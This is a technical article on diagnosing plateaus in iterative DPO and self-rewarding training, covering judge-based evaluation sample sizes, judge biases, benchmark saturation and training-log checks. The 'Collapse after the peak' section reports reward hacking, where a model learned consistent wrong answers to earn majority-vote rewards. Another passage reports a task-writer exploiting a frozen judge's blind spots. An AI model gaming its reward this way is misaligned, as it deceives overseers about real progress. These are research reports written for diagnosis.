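N = 1/(1 − η) × ([0.98 + 0.84√(0.25 − Δ²)] / Δ)².

Zhang and Fan (2026), in *The Resolution Blind Spot*, use this formula to show how often small judge-based evaluations miss real gains. Under the formula, detecting a gain from 50% to 55% of decisive comparisons requires about 783 decisive comparisons, or about 978 prompts if 20% of comparisons are indecisive. Their exact binomial calculation gives 983 prompts, or 1,966 calls to the judge.

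| Share of decisive comparisons won | Prompts, none indecisive | Prompts, 20% indecisive | Prompts, 30% indecisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90 | 113 | 129 |
| 60% | 199 | 249 | 285 |
| 55% | 786 | 983 | 1,123 |
| 53% | 2,189 | 2,737 | 3,128 |
| 52% | 4,927 | 6,159 | 7,039 |

For an evaluation of fixed size, the same formula gives the minimum detectable effect, roughly 1.4/√n for small gains. The self-rewarding experiments had about 154 decisive comparisons between their last two iterates, so they could reliably detect only a gain of 11 points or more.

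These gains are calculated without ties. Many evaluations instead count a tie as half a win, which would make the 5-point gain in the 20% column a win rate of 54%.

Ties do no harm if the judge has no preference. Forcing it to guess on those 20% of prompts would dilute the result to 54% of all comparisons, and detecting that would take about 1,220 prompts instead of 980. Ties that hide a real difference do increase the number of prompts needed. The drop in ties that Landesberg got from side-by-side comparison would cut the number needed to detect a 5-point gain from about 1,960 to 820.

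Some evaluations score each model separately, for example on questions with known answers. For these, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives

N = (2.80 × σ_D / δ)²,

where δ is the difference between the average scores and σ_D is the standard deviation of the difference on a single prompt. Models tend to succeed on the same prompts, which makes σ_D smaller. Two models that score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results, need 1,028 shared prompts. Developers can easily get half that number by mistake, because three common calculators return 736 for unpaired data, and multiplying this by 1 − 0.3 gives 515.

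Kotawala found that even the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro could not reliably separate 4 of the 9 pairs of neighbouring models in its top ten. The number rose to 6 after allowing for similar results on questions from the same subject. A developer who tests after every round and stops at the first significant result also needs a stricter threshold, because each test adds another chance of a false positive.

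### A tie that led to the wrong choice

Zhang and Fan's audit covers a project that adapted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to teach computer science in Chinese. The team first trained a series of small add-on adapters, most of them continuing from earlier ones. It then trained a new adapter from scratch, with larger batches and fact-checked examples. A DeepSeek model compared the retrained model with the deployed one on 144 questions. Each won 61 comparisons, and 22 had no clear winner. The team kept the deployed model.

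On 1,359 multiple-choice questions with known answers, the retrained model scored 70.79% and the deployed model 67.92%, a difference of 2.87 points. The retrained model correctly answered 124 questions that the deployed model missed, and the deployed model correctly answered 85 that the retrained model missed. Two equally accurate models would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time (p = 0.0084).

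The judge's tie was weak evidence that the models were equal. With 122 decisive comparisons, the retrained model's true share of wins could have been anywhere from about 41% to 59%. The evaluation had only a 16% chance of detecting a 5-point gain, so it was too small to rule out a useful one. But the judge rated written explanations, while the multiple-choice questions tested knowledge, so the models may in fact have been equally good at explaining. The audit shows that the team needed a second kind of test.

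The judge's comparisons could also show progress when the objective questions showed none. One model in the chain beat the first adapter in 87 of 126 decisive comparisons, yet none of the later models scored higher than the first on the objective questions. All of them scored significantly below the original Qwen model.

The audited runs used supervised fine-tuning, so the forgetting and the success of retraining from scratch may not apply to DPO. The sample-size formula still works for DPO because it depends only on the number of decisive comparisons and the size of the gain. Each new judge or task needs its own measurement of the indecisive rate, since the audit used one judge and one subject.

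### Why flips increase as models converge

In the audit, swapping the order of the two answers changed the judge's choice on 11.8% of prompts when one model won 69% of decisive comparisons, and on 14.6% to 21.5% when the models were closely matched. Position bias could explain the increase. If the judge adds a fixed bonus to whichever answer comes first, its choice changes with the order whenever the quality gap is smaller than the bonus, and similar models produce more of these small gaps. The audit had only seven comparisons, so the exact rates are uncertain.

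A high flip rate between similar models doesn't prove that the judge is bad. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six judges on school texts and student essays that people had rated. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its choice in 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. Across judges and datasets, how well a judge's overall ranking matched the human one correlated strongly with its consistency on distant pairs (0.90) but only weakly with its consistency on close pairs (0.25).

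This is reassuring for a developer who wants to rank very different models. But successive iterates mostly produce responses that are close in quality, so even a judge that ranks models well can find few clear winners when comparing them.

Judging each pair of responses in both orders is still worthwhile, but the benefit varies. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that using both orders raised agreement with reference labels on 400 examples by 4.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test couldn't detect gains smaller than about 4 to 5 points, so the 0.8-point gain doesn't show that the second order was useless for Pro.

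### Choosing an opponent

Many benchmarks compare every model with one fixed opponent, called an anchor. If the anchor almost always wins, a better iterate still loses most comparisons, and the win rate hardly changes.

Suppose the new iterate would beat the old one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win rate against an anchor as strong as the old iterate rises from 50% to 55%, but against an anchor that beat the old iterate 95% of the time, it rises only from 5% to 6%. The table gives the number of prompts needed to detect the gain, assuming no ties and that the two iterates' results against the anchor are independent. A positive correlation between those results would lower the last two numbers in the table.

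| Comparison | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| New iterate directly against the old one | about 790 |
| Both against an equally strong anchor | about 1,570 |
| Both against an anchor that beats the old iterate 95% of the time | about 7,600 |

A very weak anchor wastes comparisons in the same way, because both iterates nearly always beat it.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern with 22 anchors on Arena-Hard-v2.0, which has 750 prompts. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, beat all the others on about 500 of them. The paper calls a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with the mid-ranked o3 Mini. Detecting a 55–45 split would take an estimated 1,372 prompts with o3 and 1,012 with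 o3 Mini, both more than the benchmark contains. These estimates are for a one-sided test, which needs fewer prompts than the two-sided test above.

The researchers recommend comparing models directly when there is a natural opponent. In iterative training, this is usually the previous iterate, but the comparison should also include older iterates, because a model can keep beating its predecessor and still end up no better than an earlier version. If the developer uses an outside anchor, it may become too weak as the model improves. The developer can then replace it and judge one iterate against both the old and new anchors to link the two scales.

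### Saturated benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow, and stagnated when the scores are indistinguishable but not near that ceiling. Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 had high or very high saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the saturation rates among these benchmarks as 54.5% for those more than five years old and 42.9% for those under two.

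Their saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with its standard error:

index = exp(−(gap / standard error)²).

The standard error in the saturation index uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. A benchmark with 1,000 questions counts as having about 32. If its first and fifth models score 96% and 94%, the index is 0.88, which counts as high saturation. Using all 1,000 questions would give 0.01. The high-saturation label is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that a benchmark can't separate two particular iterates. It is also based on the strongest models available, and a test that is too easy for them may suit a 7-billion-parameter model well.

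When a benchmark is saturated, the way models reach their answers may still be informative. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had judges compare transcripts of correctly solved problems and used the results to predict performance on harder ones. The squared prediction error was 5.3 times lower than that of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of earlier ones. The method was less reliable in other periods, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models. The tests involved separate model releases, so it is unknown whether the method could distinguish successive iterates.

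### Diluted gains and leaked questions

A gain on some prompts can be hard to detect in the overall average. If a new iterate wins 70% of decisive comparisons on 22% of the prompts and 50% on the rest, it wins 54.4% overall. Detecting the gain takes about 1,010 decisive comparisons across the whole set, but only about 47 on the prompts that improved.

Zhang and Fan describe a case where a coarse evaluation seems to have hidden progress. They found 39 low-scoring questions in a set of 176 and trained a new model on examples aimed at those failures. The judge rated the new and old models almost even over the whole set, 69 to 71, but the new model won 22 to 9 on the 39 targeted questions. Zhang and Fan think the questions the old model already answered well diluted the overall result.

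Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the new model must have won fewer than half of the 109 decisive comparisons on the other questions. It may have become slightly worse on those questions, or the shortfall may be due to chance. The 22–9 result is probably inflated too. When questions are chosen because the old model scored badly, they include some on which it was just unlucky, and a new model would do better on those even if it hadn't improved. To avoid this, the developer can use one set of samples to choose the difficult questions and another to compare the models.

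Another problem with this result is that test questions leaked into the training data, which the team had written from the evaluation failures. Zhang and Fan measured overlap using short runs of shared characters, and found 12 pairs with substantial overlap and three exact copies. They estimate that leakage inflated the win rate by 6 points, from 69% on a clean test to 75% on a contaminated one. But the effect of the leak on the win rate is uncertain, because the two tests contained different questions and the contaminated one had only 32 decisive comparisons, which gives a standard error of nearly 8 points.

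### Correcting for a judge's errors

More prompts reduce random error, but they don't correct a judge that often disagrees with people. Let θ be the share of comparisons in which people prefer the new model. The judge agrees with them in a fraction q₁ of those cases, and in a fraction q₀ of the cases where people prefer the opponent. Its expected win rate for the new model is

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

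If q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the slope is 0.6, so a true gain from 50% to 55% appears as a gain from 60% to 63%. Detecting the smaller gain takes nearly three times as many prompts.

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

This correction turns 60% and 63% back into 50% and 55%, but it multiplies the random error by the same factor as the gap, so a difference that was too small to detect remains too small. The developer also has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from human labels, which adds more uncertainty.

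Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that, with these error rates and a raw score of 30%, a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 human labels, even with unlimited test prompts. When they corrected GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two answers, the correction removed most of the bias, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to detect a 5-point gain.

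The intervals can be much wider when the judge is weak. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used human votes on three pairs of recent models and set aside 10% of the votes, fewer than 50 per pair, for calibration. The Rogan–Gladen correction gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, q₀ + q₁ was only 1.14, so a true 5-point gain would change the raw score by 0.7 points.

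Another method, PPI++, starts from the average human label in the calibration sample. It then adjusts that average according to how the judge's verdicts on the sample differ from its verdicts on the remaining prompts:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on remaining prompts − judge's average on the sample).

The factor λ sets the judge's weight and shrinks toward zero if the judge is uninformative. This method gave intervals of 27 to 30 points. A simple calculation suggests that the human labels alone would have given about 25, so these judges added little or nothing. Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena would be better than spending the same labelling budget on direct human evaluation. GPT-4.1-mini was better on AlpacaEval, an easier task for the judge.

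PPI++ needs a calibration sample that represents the answers under evaluation, so labels from round one can bias the result in round four. Rogan–Gladen allows the true win rate to change between rounds but assumes that the judge's error rates don't. Preference training can break that assumption too, if the model learns a style that the judge overrates. Labelling some new answers in each round is safer.

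Telling the judge to ignore superficial features can make an evaluation coarser. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, where one answer had added citation formatting. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time on one dataset. Stricter instructions suppressed this preference but also led judges to declare ties on pairs where human annotators agreed that one answer was moderately better. The judges still mostly picked correct answers over wrong ones, so a test of obvious errors wouldn't have exposed the loss of sensitivity. A developer who changes the judge's prompt can check it on pairs with a known, moderate difference in quality.

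### Longer answers and higher win rates

Judges often prefer longer answers, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74% of decisive comparisons. After the models revised their summaries toward a common word count, the longer one won about 57%.

Repeated training can amplify this preference. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds on its own answers, with labels from a reward model. The first round used existing answers instead. They compared ordinary iterative DPO with a version that adds a length term to the loss:

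−log σ(βΔ + α(chosen length − rejected length)).

After the first round, α is 0.02. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the added term is 2, and the pair's initial loss weight falls from 0.50 to 0.12. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88. The model therefore learns less from pairs in which the longer response was chosen.

The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Preview on AlpacaEval 2.

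| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4% | 17.7% | 1,376 |
| Ordinary iterative DPO, round 3 | 57.6% | 45.5% | about 5,600 |
| With length term, round 1 | 30.5% | 29.4% | 2,058 |
| With length term, round 2 | 41.7% | 42.1% | 1,938 |
| With length term, round 3 | 50.3% | 50.5% | 2,045 |

Ordinary iterative DPO produced the model with the highest raw win rate, but its answers were about four times as long as the starting model's, and some contained meaningless repetition. After length correction, the regularized model led by 5 points. The ordinary model still scored well above the starting model's 17.7%, so length explains only part of its gain.

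Even the regularized model's steady rise hid a loss. Between the first and third rounds, its score on GSM8K fell from 73.7% to 65.8%.

Length-controlled scoring fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from several factors, including the difference in length. It then removes the length term and recalculates the win rate, as *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) explains. For example, suppose every prompt behaves alike and the raw win rate is 57.6%, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.31. If the length term contributes 0.49, removing it leaves −0.18, a win rate of 45.5%.

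The length correction can also hide real progress, because longer answers sometimes contain more useful information. AdapAlpaca instead compares answers of similar length, rather than adjusting the score afterwards. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's labels scored poorly on AlpacaEval 2, and its answers were about 200 characters longer than those of a model trained on simpler labels. The researchers think the length correction probably caused the low score. Without a comparison at equal length, it isn't clear whether the extra text was padding.

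Some judges push models toward shorter answers. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), the judge preferred the shorter response in 68% of the pairs on which its verdicts agreed. One DPO run cut the median answer from 237 characters to 75, and the researchers rejected the model. Adding a small supervised fine-tuning term to the loss kept the median at 156. Recording answer length in every round, alongside the raw and length-controlled win rates, would reveal a drift toward shorter or longer answers.

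## Plateaus that are real

Some runs stop improving even on tests large enough to detect a useful gain. A better evaluation would only confirm the plateau, so the developer has to find out what the training lacks.

### Four runs, round by round

Pang and colleagues used Iterative RPO to train Llama 2 70B on grade-school math with an exact answer checker. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, started from models already trained with DPO. Their method, DICE, ranks a model's new responses by their log-ratios from the latest round of training, minus a length penalty, so it needs no separate judge. Xie (2026), in *Formula SPIN*, adapted SPIN to spreadsheet formulas. FormulaSPIN gives full weight to pairs in which the model's formula computes the wrong result, and little weight to pairs in which it is correct but differs from the demonstration.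 The proof-rewriting system ImProver 2 counts the steps or named lemmas that its best of 16 attempts removes from a proof.

| Run and measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative RPO, GSM8K accuracy | 55.6% | 73.1% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 81.6% | 1.1 points |
| DICE on Zephyr-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% | – | about 1.4 points |
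| DICE on Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% | – | about 1.5 points |
| FormulaSPIN, exact match | 68.2% | 70.1% | 72.5% | 74.1% | 74.9% | 0.4 points |
| ImProver 2, steps removed per proof | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 | not reported |
| ImProver 2, lemmas removed per proof | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | – | not reported |

The standard errors reflect only the number of test questions, not the variation between training runs. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

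The last round of Iterative RPO gained half a point, less than the standard error, so it may not have improved the model at all. DICE's scores fell by about seven points in the third round on both models, more than three standard errors each time, which is a decline rather than a plateau.

FormulaSPIN was still improving slowly on data like its training set. But on 2,167 examples from real-world spreadsheets, it rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over four rounds and then scored 68.9% and 69.2%. The standard error on those examples is about one point, so the last three scores are indistinguishable. Xie averaged three seeds but doesn't report their spread. Xie also lowered the learning rate and raised β for the fourth round, much as in the original SPIN experiments. These changes could account for part of the slowdown.

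ImProver 2 peaked in round two on lemma removal and in round three on step removal and a measure of modularity. The share of proofs it shortened was 12.5%, 13.1%, 12.1% and 13.1% over the four rounds, so this share levelled off after the first round. The reported shares are all consistent with a test set of 321 theorems, which would give a standard error of nearly two percentage points.

All four runs reused the same prompts in every round. Pang's team and the DICE researchers both suspect that this limited their runs, but neither tried new prompts. When Pang's team doubled the number of first-round pairs from the same problems, they got 74.8%. A second round with samples from the updated model gave 78.0%, so sampling from the updated model helped more than adding pairs from the old one.

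### The gap between writing and judging

A model can learn from its own judgments only while it recognises better answers than it usually writes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the judge keeps − accuracy of all the model's answers.

If training makes the model reproduce the kept answers perfectly, its accuracy rises by exactly this gap.

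Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 60 are correct. Its judge accepts 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, keeping 48 correct and 16 wrong. The kept answers are 75% correct, so the gap is 15 points. In general, if a share q of the answers is correct and the judge accepts a fraction a of the correct ones and b of the wrong ones,

gap = q(1 − q)(a − b) / (qa + (1 − q)b).

The gap is zero when the answers are all right or all wrong, because the judge has nothing to choose between. It is also zero when a = b, because the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

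If a and b never changed, the odds of a correct answer would double every round and the model would approach 100%. But a judge's mistakes are rarely random, and the errors that it accepts are the ones that survive. Suppose that 30 of the 40 wrong answers contain obvious errors, which the judge accepts 20% of the time, and that 10 contain a subtle error that it always accepts. It still accepts 40% of wrong answers at the start, but later rounds go differently:

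| Round | Correct | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Accepted by the judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 64.0% | +15.0 |
| 1 | 75.0% | 9.4% | 15.6% | 77.5% | +2.4 |
| 2 | 77.4% | 2.4% | 20.2% | 82.6% | −2.4 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.6% | 24.4% | 84.5% | −4.0 |

Accuracy peaks in round two and then falls, while the judge's approval keeps rising.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen-1.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each model judged its own solutions to GSM8K problems and then trained on those it accepted. The smallest model started with 53.2% accuracy and a gap of 4.1 points, and the largest with 74.6% and 3.6 points. The gap shrank at a similar rate at every size, falling almost to zero within two or three rounds. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged by giving a probability of "correct" without reasoning first, the gap vanished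 after one round.

Measuring the gap separately from the score showed that some of the progress was false. In the first round, the two smaller models improved by more than their gap could account for, because fine-tuning had also taught them the required answer format.

On some tasks, there is almost no gap to begin with. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, but its gap was at most 0.3 points, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, which are easy to check in principle, the same model solved 8.8% and had a gap of 17 points, while the 7-billion-parameter version had no gap.

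These experiments used fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on accepted answers. DPO also learns from rejected answers, so it may plateau at a different round, but it depends just as much on the judge's ability to distinguish good answers from bad.

### Exhausted prompts

If a run has stalled because the model now solves each prompt either every time or never, new prompts that it solves only some of the time should restart progress without changing the model or the checker.

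Pang's run fits this explanation only in part. When the final model answered each test problem 32 times and took a majority vote, it scored 88.7%, seven points above its single-answer score. Its samples on unseen problems therefore still held usable information, as one would expect if only the training problems had stopped providing it. But each round still produced at least 55,000 pairs at up to ten per problem, so the model was still giving some wrong answers on roughly three quarters of the 7,500 training problems. Some of these may have been mistakes it would rarely make under normal sampling, because the researchers had raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for the last two rounds.

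FormulaSPIN's supply of useful pairs hardly shrank either. Xie's figures imply that the share of its generated formulas that ran but gave the wrong result fell only from 11.5% to 9.9% over the four rounds.

In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence that prompts matter. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B by reinforcement learning to answer questions with a search tool, and accuracy rose steadily as they increased the number of generated tasks from 1,000 to 10,000 and then 46,000. In their full system, the model also writes new tasks each round, trying to make them harder if it succeeds more than half the time and easier otherwise. This system kept improving after several other methods had levelled off. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) also generates new problems every round and removes duplicates of earlier ones. But both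 systems update the judge along with the prompts, so their results don't isolate the effect of new prompts. The prompts also have to be new in substance, since R-Zero's scores fell while most of its new questions repeated old ones.

### A judge that no longer discriminates

If the judge is the limit, better labels should restart progress on the same prompts. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this test in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They trained Gemma 3 4B with DPO on its own answers to logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The model judged each answer several times, and the researchers discarded answers when its verdicts were too divided. In some runs, they used the known solutions instead of the model's verdicts for the last round.

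| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One self-labelled round | 40.7% |
| Two self-labelled rounds | 43.3% |
| Three self-labelled rounds | 44.1% |
| One round with exact labels | 46.6% |
| One self-labelled round, then one with exact labels | 53.2% |
| Two self-labelled rounds, then one with exact labels | 52.6% |

The third self-labelled round gained 0.8 points, well within the standard deviation of about two points across seeds. That gain came from the best of several filtering thresholds, and two others produced models that scored below the best second-round model. Using exact labels in the same round raised accuracy by more than nine points. The self-labelled run had therefore plateaued, and neither the puzzles nor the model's capacity could explain why.

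A better judging procedure can sometimes replace exact labels. Gemma 3 12B reached 52.8% when it criticised and revised its answers over several turns, compared with 53.6% for training with known solutions. Song and colleagues found that combining judging methods also helps. With Qwen-2 7B, three methods gave gaps of 4.7, 2.4 and 2.0 points separately, and keeping only answers that passed all three gave 5.5. Making the comparison easier can also help a weak judge, which may partly explain why rejected responses from the initial model worked well in Temporal Self-Rewarding.

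A frozen judge becomes less useful as the model improves. When Song's team held the judge fixed and tried stronger generators, the gap shrank because better models make errors that are harder to spot. Sun and colleagues found that a frozen judge stalled their whole system because the part of the model that wrote tasks learned to exploit the judge's blind spots. Training the judge on each round's new data reduced the problem, and adding a small amount of real verification data late in training raised the limit on performance further.

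DICE uses log-ratio rewards as its judge. On 500 pairs from the first round, these rewards agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a conventional reward model trained on the same data. The researchers report no such check for round three, when the scores dropped, so it is unknown whether the judge had become less reliable by then.

### Better answers the model can't find

Even a perfect judge can't select an answer that the model never samples. This may be why ImProver 2 stopped improving. Its labels were reliable, because the proof checker verifies every rewrite and the score is a simple count. Shorter proofs that the checker would have accepted also existed, since GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, given the same supporting information about each proof, removed 0.875 steps on average, compared with 0.330 for the trained 7-billion-parameter model.

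*ImProver 2* also reports that 46% of the lemma-removing rewrites compiled in round two but only 37% in round three. The model was producing more broken proofs as its score fell, so it hadn't simply run out of possible improvements.

A model on a real plateau needs a source of better answers, such as a stronger model, human demonstrations, hints or many more samples. If extra samples contain better answers, the model can already produce them and training can make them more common. If thousands of samples contain none, the model probably needs outside examples or more capacity. Wu and colleagues found that later rounds mostly taught models to select answers they could already produce, which suggests that ordinary iteration does little to extend what a model can do. In Qi's experiments, a model trained on puzzles with two or three people solved only 30% of puzzles with six to eight, even after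 the final round with exact labels.

A faulty judge can cause this limit. In Song's experiments on the 7-billion-parameter model, the chance of finding at least one correct answer among many samples fell over the rounds when the judge was either the model itself or the 72-billion-parameter model, but not when ground-truth labels were used. Both judges accepted some wrong answers, and the model being trained produced those answers more and more often. Replacing the judge at that point may not be enough, because the right answers have become too rare to sample.

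### The true optimum of the signal

If the model has reached the optimum of its preference signal, only a different target will help. New prompts of the same kind, extra samples and a more accurate version of the same judge won't.

SPIN trains a model to match the demonstrations, so a model that reaches the optimum also reproduces their flaws. Xie inspected 500 reference formulas and found that about 18% could have been more concise or idiomatic. Improving on those would require better demonstrations.

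FormulaSPIN had not reached that point, since it still computed the wrong result for 13% of test questions. Its demonstrations could also have taught it more under a different loss. On the same data, ordinary SPIN reached only 70.6% exact match because it treated correct formulas as mistakes whenever they differed from the demonstration, and reweighting those pairs raised the score to 74.9%. None of the four runs offers clear evidence of a true optimum.

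### What the guarantees for self-rewarding cover

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves that a self-rewarding loop settles down when the reward is the model's own log-probability for each response. The theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite (most probable) response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

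Here n is the number of pairs per round and T is the number of rounds. κ₀ is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the initial model's probability for its most likely response, so it is large when the model spreads its probability over many responses. c is the lowest probability that any iterate assigns to its most likely response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely.

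With n = 10,000, c = 0.01 and κ₀ = 50, the bracket is 17.1 after one round, 12.1 after two, 10.6 after three and 10.2 after four. The initial model's influence fades quickly and the bound levels off. The paper compares this pattern to the early gains and later plateaus in real runs.

The proof assumes that the class of models contains the exact optimum of the training objective, that the KL penalty is weak (β of order 1/√n or less), and that c and γ stay above zero throughout. It also uses a squared loss instead of DPO's usual one. Because the paper defines c over all iterates, including the initial model, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The initial model's term is therefore never larger than the 1/√c beside it, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

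The guarantee is also weak for long responses. If a model gives each token of its most likely 200-token response a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. With c that small and 10,000 pairs, the initial model's influence hardly fades from one round to the next, and the bound is far above 1.

Most importantly, success in the theorem means greater confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. At β = 1, each exact round squares the odds, so the wrong answer's probability rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds.

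### Collapse after the peak

Rewarding agreement can produce the same failure in practice. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which a model samples several answers to a math problem and earns a reward for those that match the majority. Held-out accuracy rose at first, then collapsed with longer training, while the reward and the KL penalty jumped. The model had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended task better. The same thing happened on a second dataset after more than two passes over the data.

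Even a reward from outside the model can stay flat while the model gets worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run in which the training reward held at about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. The developers suspected that responses were hitting the length limit and doubled it, but training collapsed again by step 1,416, and they concluded that the shape of the reward had caused the collapse.

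Both runs used reinforcement learning, which keeps updating against the reward. Iterative DPO usually stops after a few rounds, so it may end before such a collapse begins. Among these runs, the third-round drop in DICE is the DPO result closest to such a collapse. Calling it reward hacking would require evidence that the model's own reward for its answers kept rising as their quality fell, and the researchers don't report that measurement.

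## Telling the causes apart in a stalled run

The developer has to find the cause of a stall before choosing a remedy. New prompts won't help if the updates never reach the weights, and a higher learning rate won't help if the judge's choices are random. The training log is the natural place to start, but it doesn't contain most of the evidence.

### What a standard log contains

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documents the DPO code in TRL, a widely used open-source library. By default, the trainer records averages every ten updates, including the loss, learning rate, gradient norm and entropy of the model's next-token predictions. It also logs average log-probabilities and "rewards", which are log-ratios multiplied by β, for the chosen and rejected responses. Finally, it records the average scaled margin and the share of pairs with a positive margin.

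The list doesn't include loss weights for individual pairs, KL divergence, win rate or a count of changed model weights. Evaluation on held-out pairs is off by default. The trainer computes entropy on the responses in the dataset, not on new samples, so it doesn't measure output diversity. The gradient norm is measured before clipping, so it can be much larger than the norm of the gradient that reaches the optimizer.

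The share of pairs with a positive margin can also mislead. When a round starts from its own reference model, every margin is initially zero, so the share should begin at 0% instead of 50%. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), which studies DPO on several datasets in sequence, gives ties half credit, so 50% means no change. It also measures every stage against the same base model.

Two of the trainer's defaults matter in iterative training. If the developer supplies no reference model, the trainer uses the run's starting model, so launching each round as a new run refreshes the reference. As *TPMM-DPO* points out, this also changes the objective. The loss curves of different rounds are then no longer comparable. The trainer also cuts sequences after 1,024 tokens, which can make two long solutions identical if they differ only in their final answers. A model whose answers grow longer each round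 could lose its training signal this way, and the log would contain no sign of the cause.

### A report with too little information

In *Why is my DPO validation loss not decreasing?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the training loss fell from 0.667 to 0.640 between weight updates 50 and 100, while the validation loss rose from 0.704 to 0.711. The poster had tried several strategies and didn't know what to change next.

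The learning rate was still rising, from 2×10⁻⁶ to 4×10⁻⁶, so it was too early to call this a plateau. In the validation entries, the chosen reward minus the rejected reward is exactly a tenth of the average margin, so β was 0.1. If every validation pair had the average margin of −0.15, the loss after 50 updates would be 0.700. The actual loss was 0.004 higher, which implies that the margins varied, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. After 100 updates, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 2.8. The model's preferences on these pairs were changing more and more, but on average they weren't moving toward the labels.

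One possible reason is that the two sets contain different kinds of pairs. The reference model gave the rejected response a log-probability about 38 units higher than the chosen one in training, but about 19 units lower in validation. If the chosen response was usually the longer of the pair in one set and the shorter in the other, a preference for long answers would help on the first set and hurt on the second.

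The post doesn't give the number of validation pairs. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the average margin would be 0.17, and −0.15 could easily be chance. With 2,000 pairs, it would be 0.04. The post also leaves out where the labels came from and what the model wrote. The log isn't enough to identify the cause, but comparing the lengths and sources of the two sets would be a sensible next step.

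### Checks in order of cost

No study covered here tests the whole sequence below. Published experiments support relabelling fresh pairs, comparing real labels with random ones, and changing one part of a stalled loop. The positive control for DPO and the order of the checks are inferences from how the loss and the optimizer work. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) offers a similar guide for reinforcement learning that matches each symptom to a first check.

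**Did the weights and the outputs change?** A test from Hugging Face copies the model's weights, trains briefly, and fails if any nonzero block of weights stays the same. It uses a learning rate of 0.9, almost a million times the trainer's default, and one changed number is enough for a block to pass. Passing shows that the code can update the weights, but a run that loses 99% of its updates to bf16 rounding could still pass. The developer should therefore count unchanged weights at the run's real learning rate. The developer can also sample answers to 50 prompts from the last two iterates at temperature zero. If all 50 match word for word, the server may be loading the same checkpoint twice.

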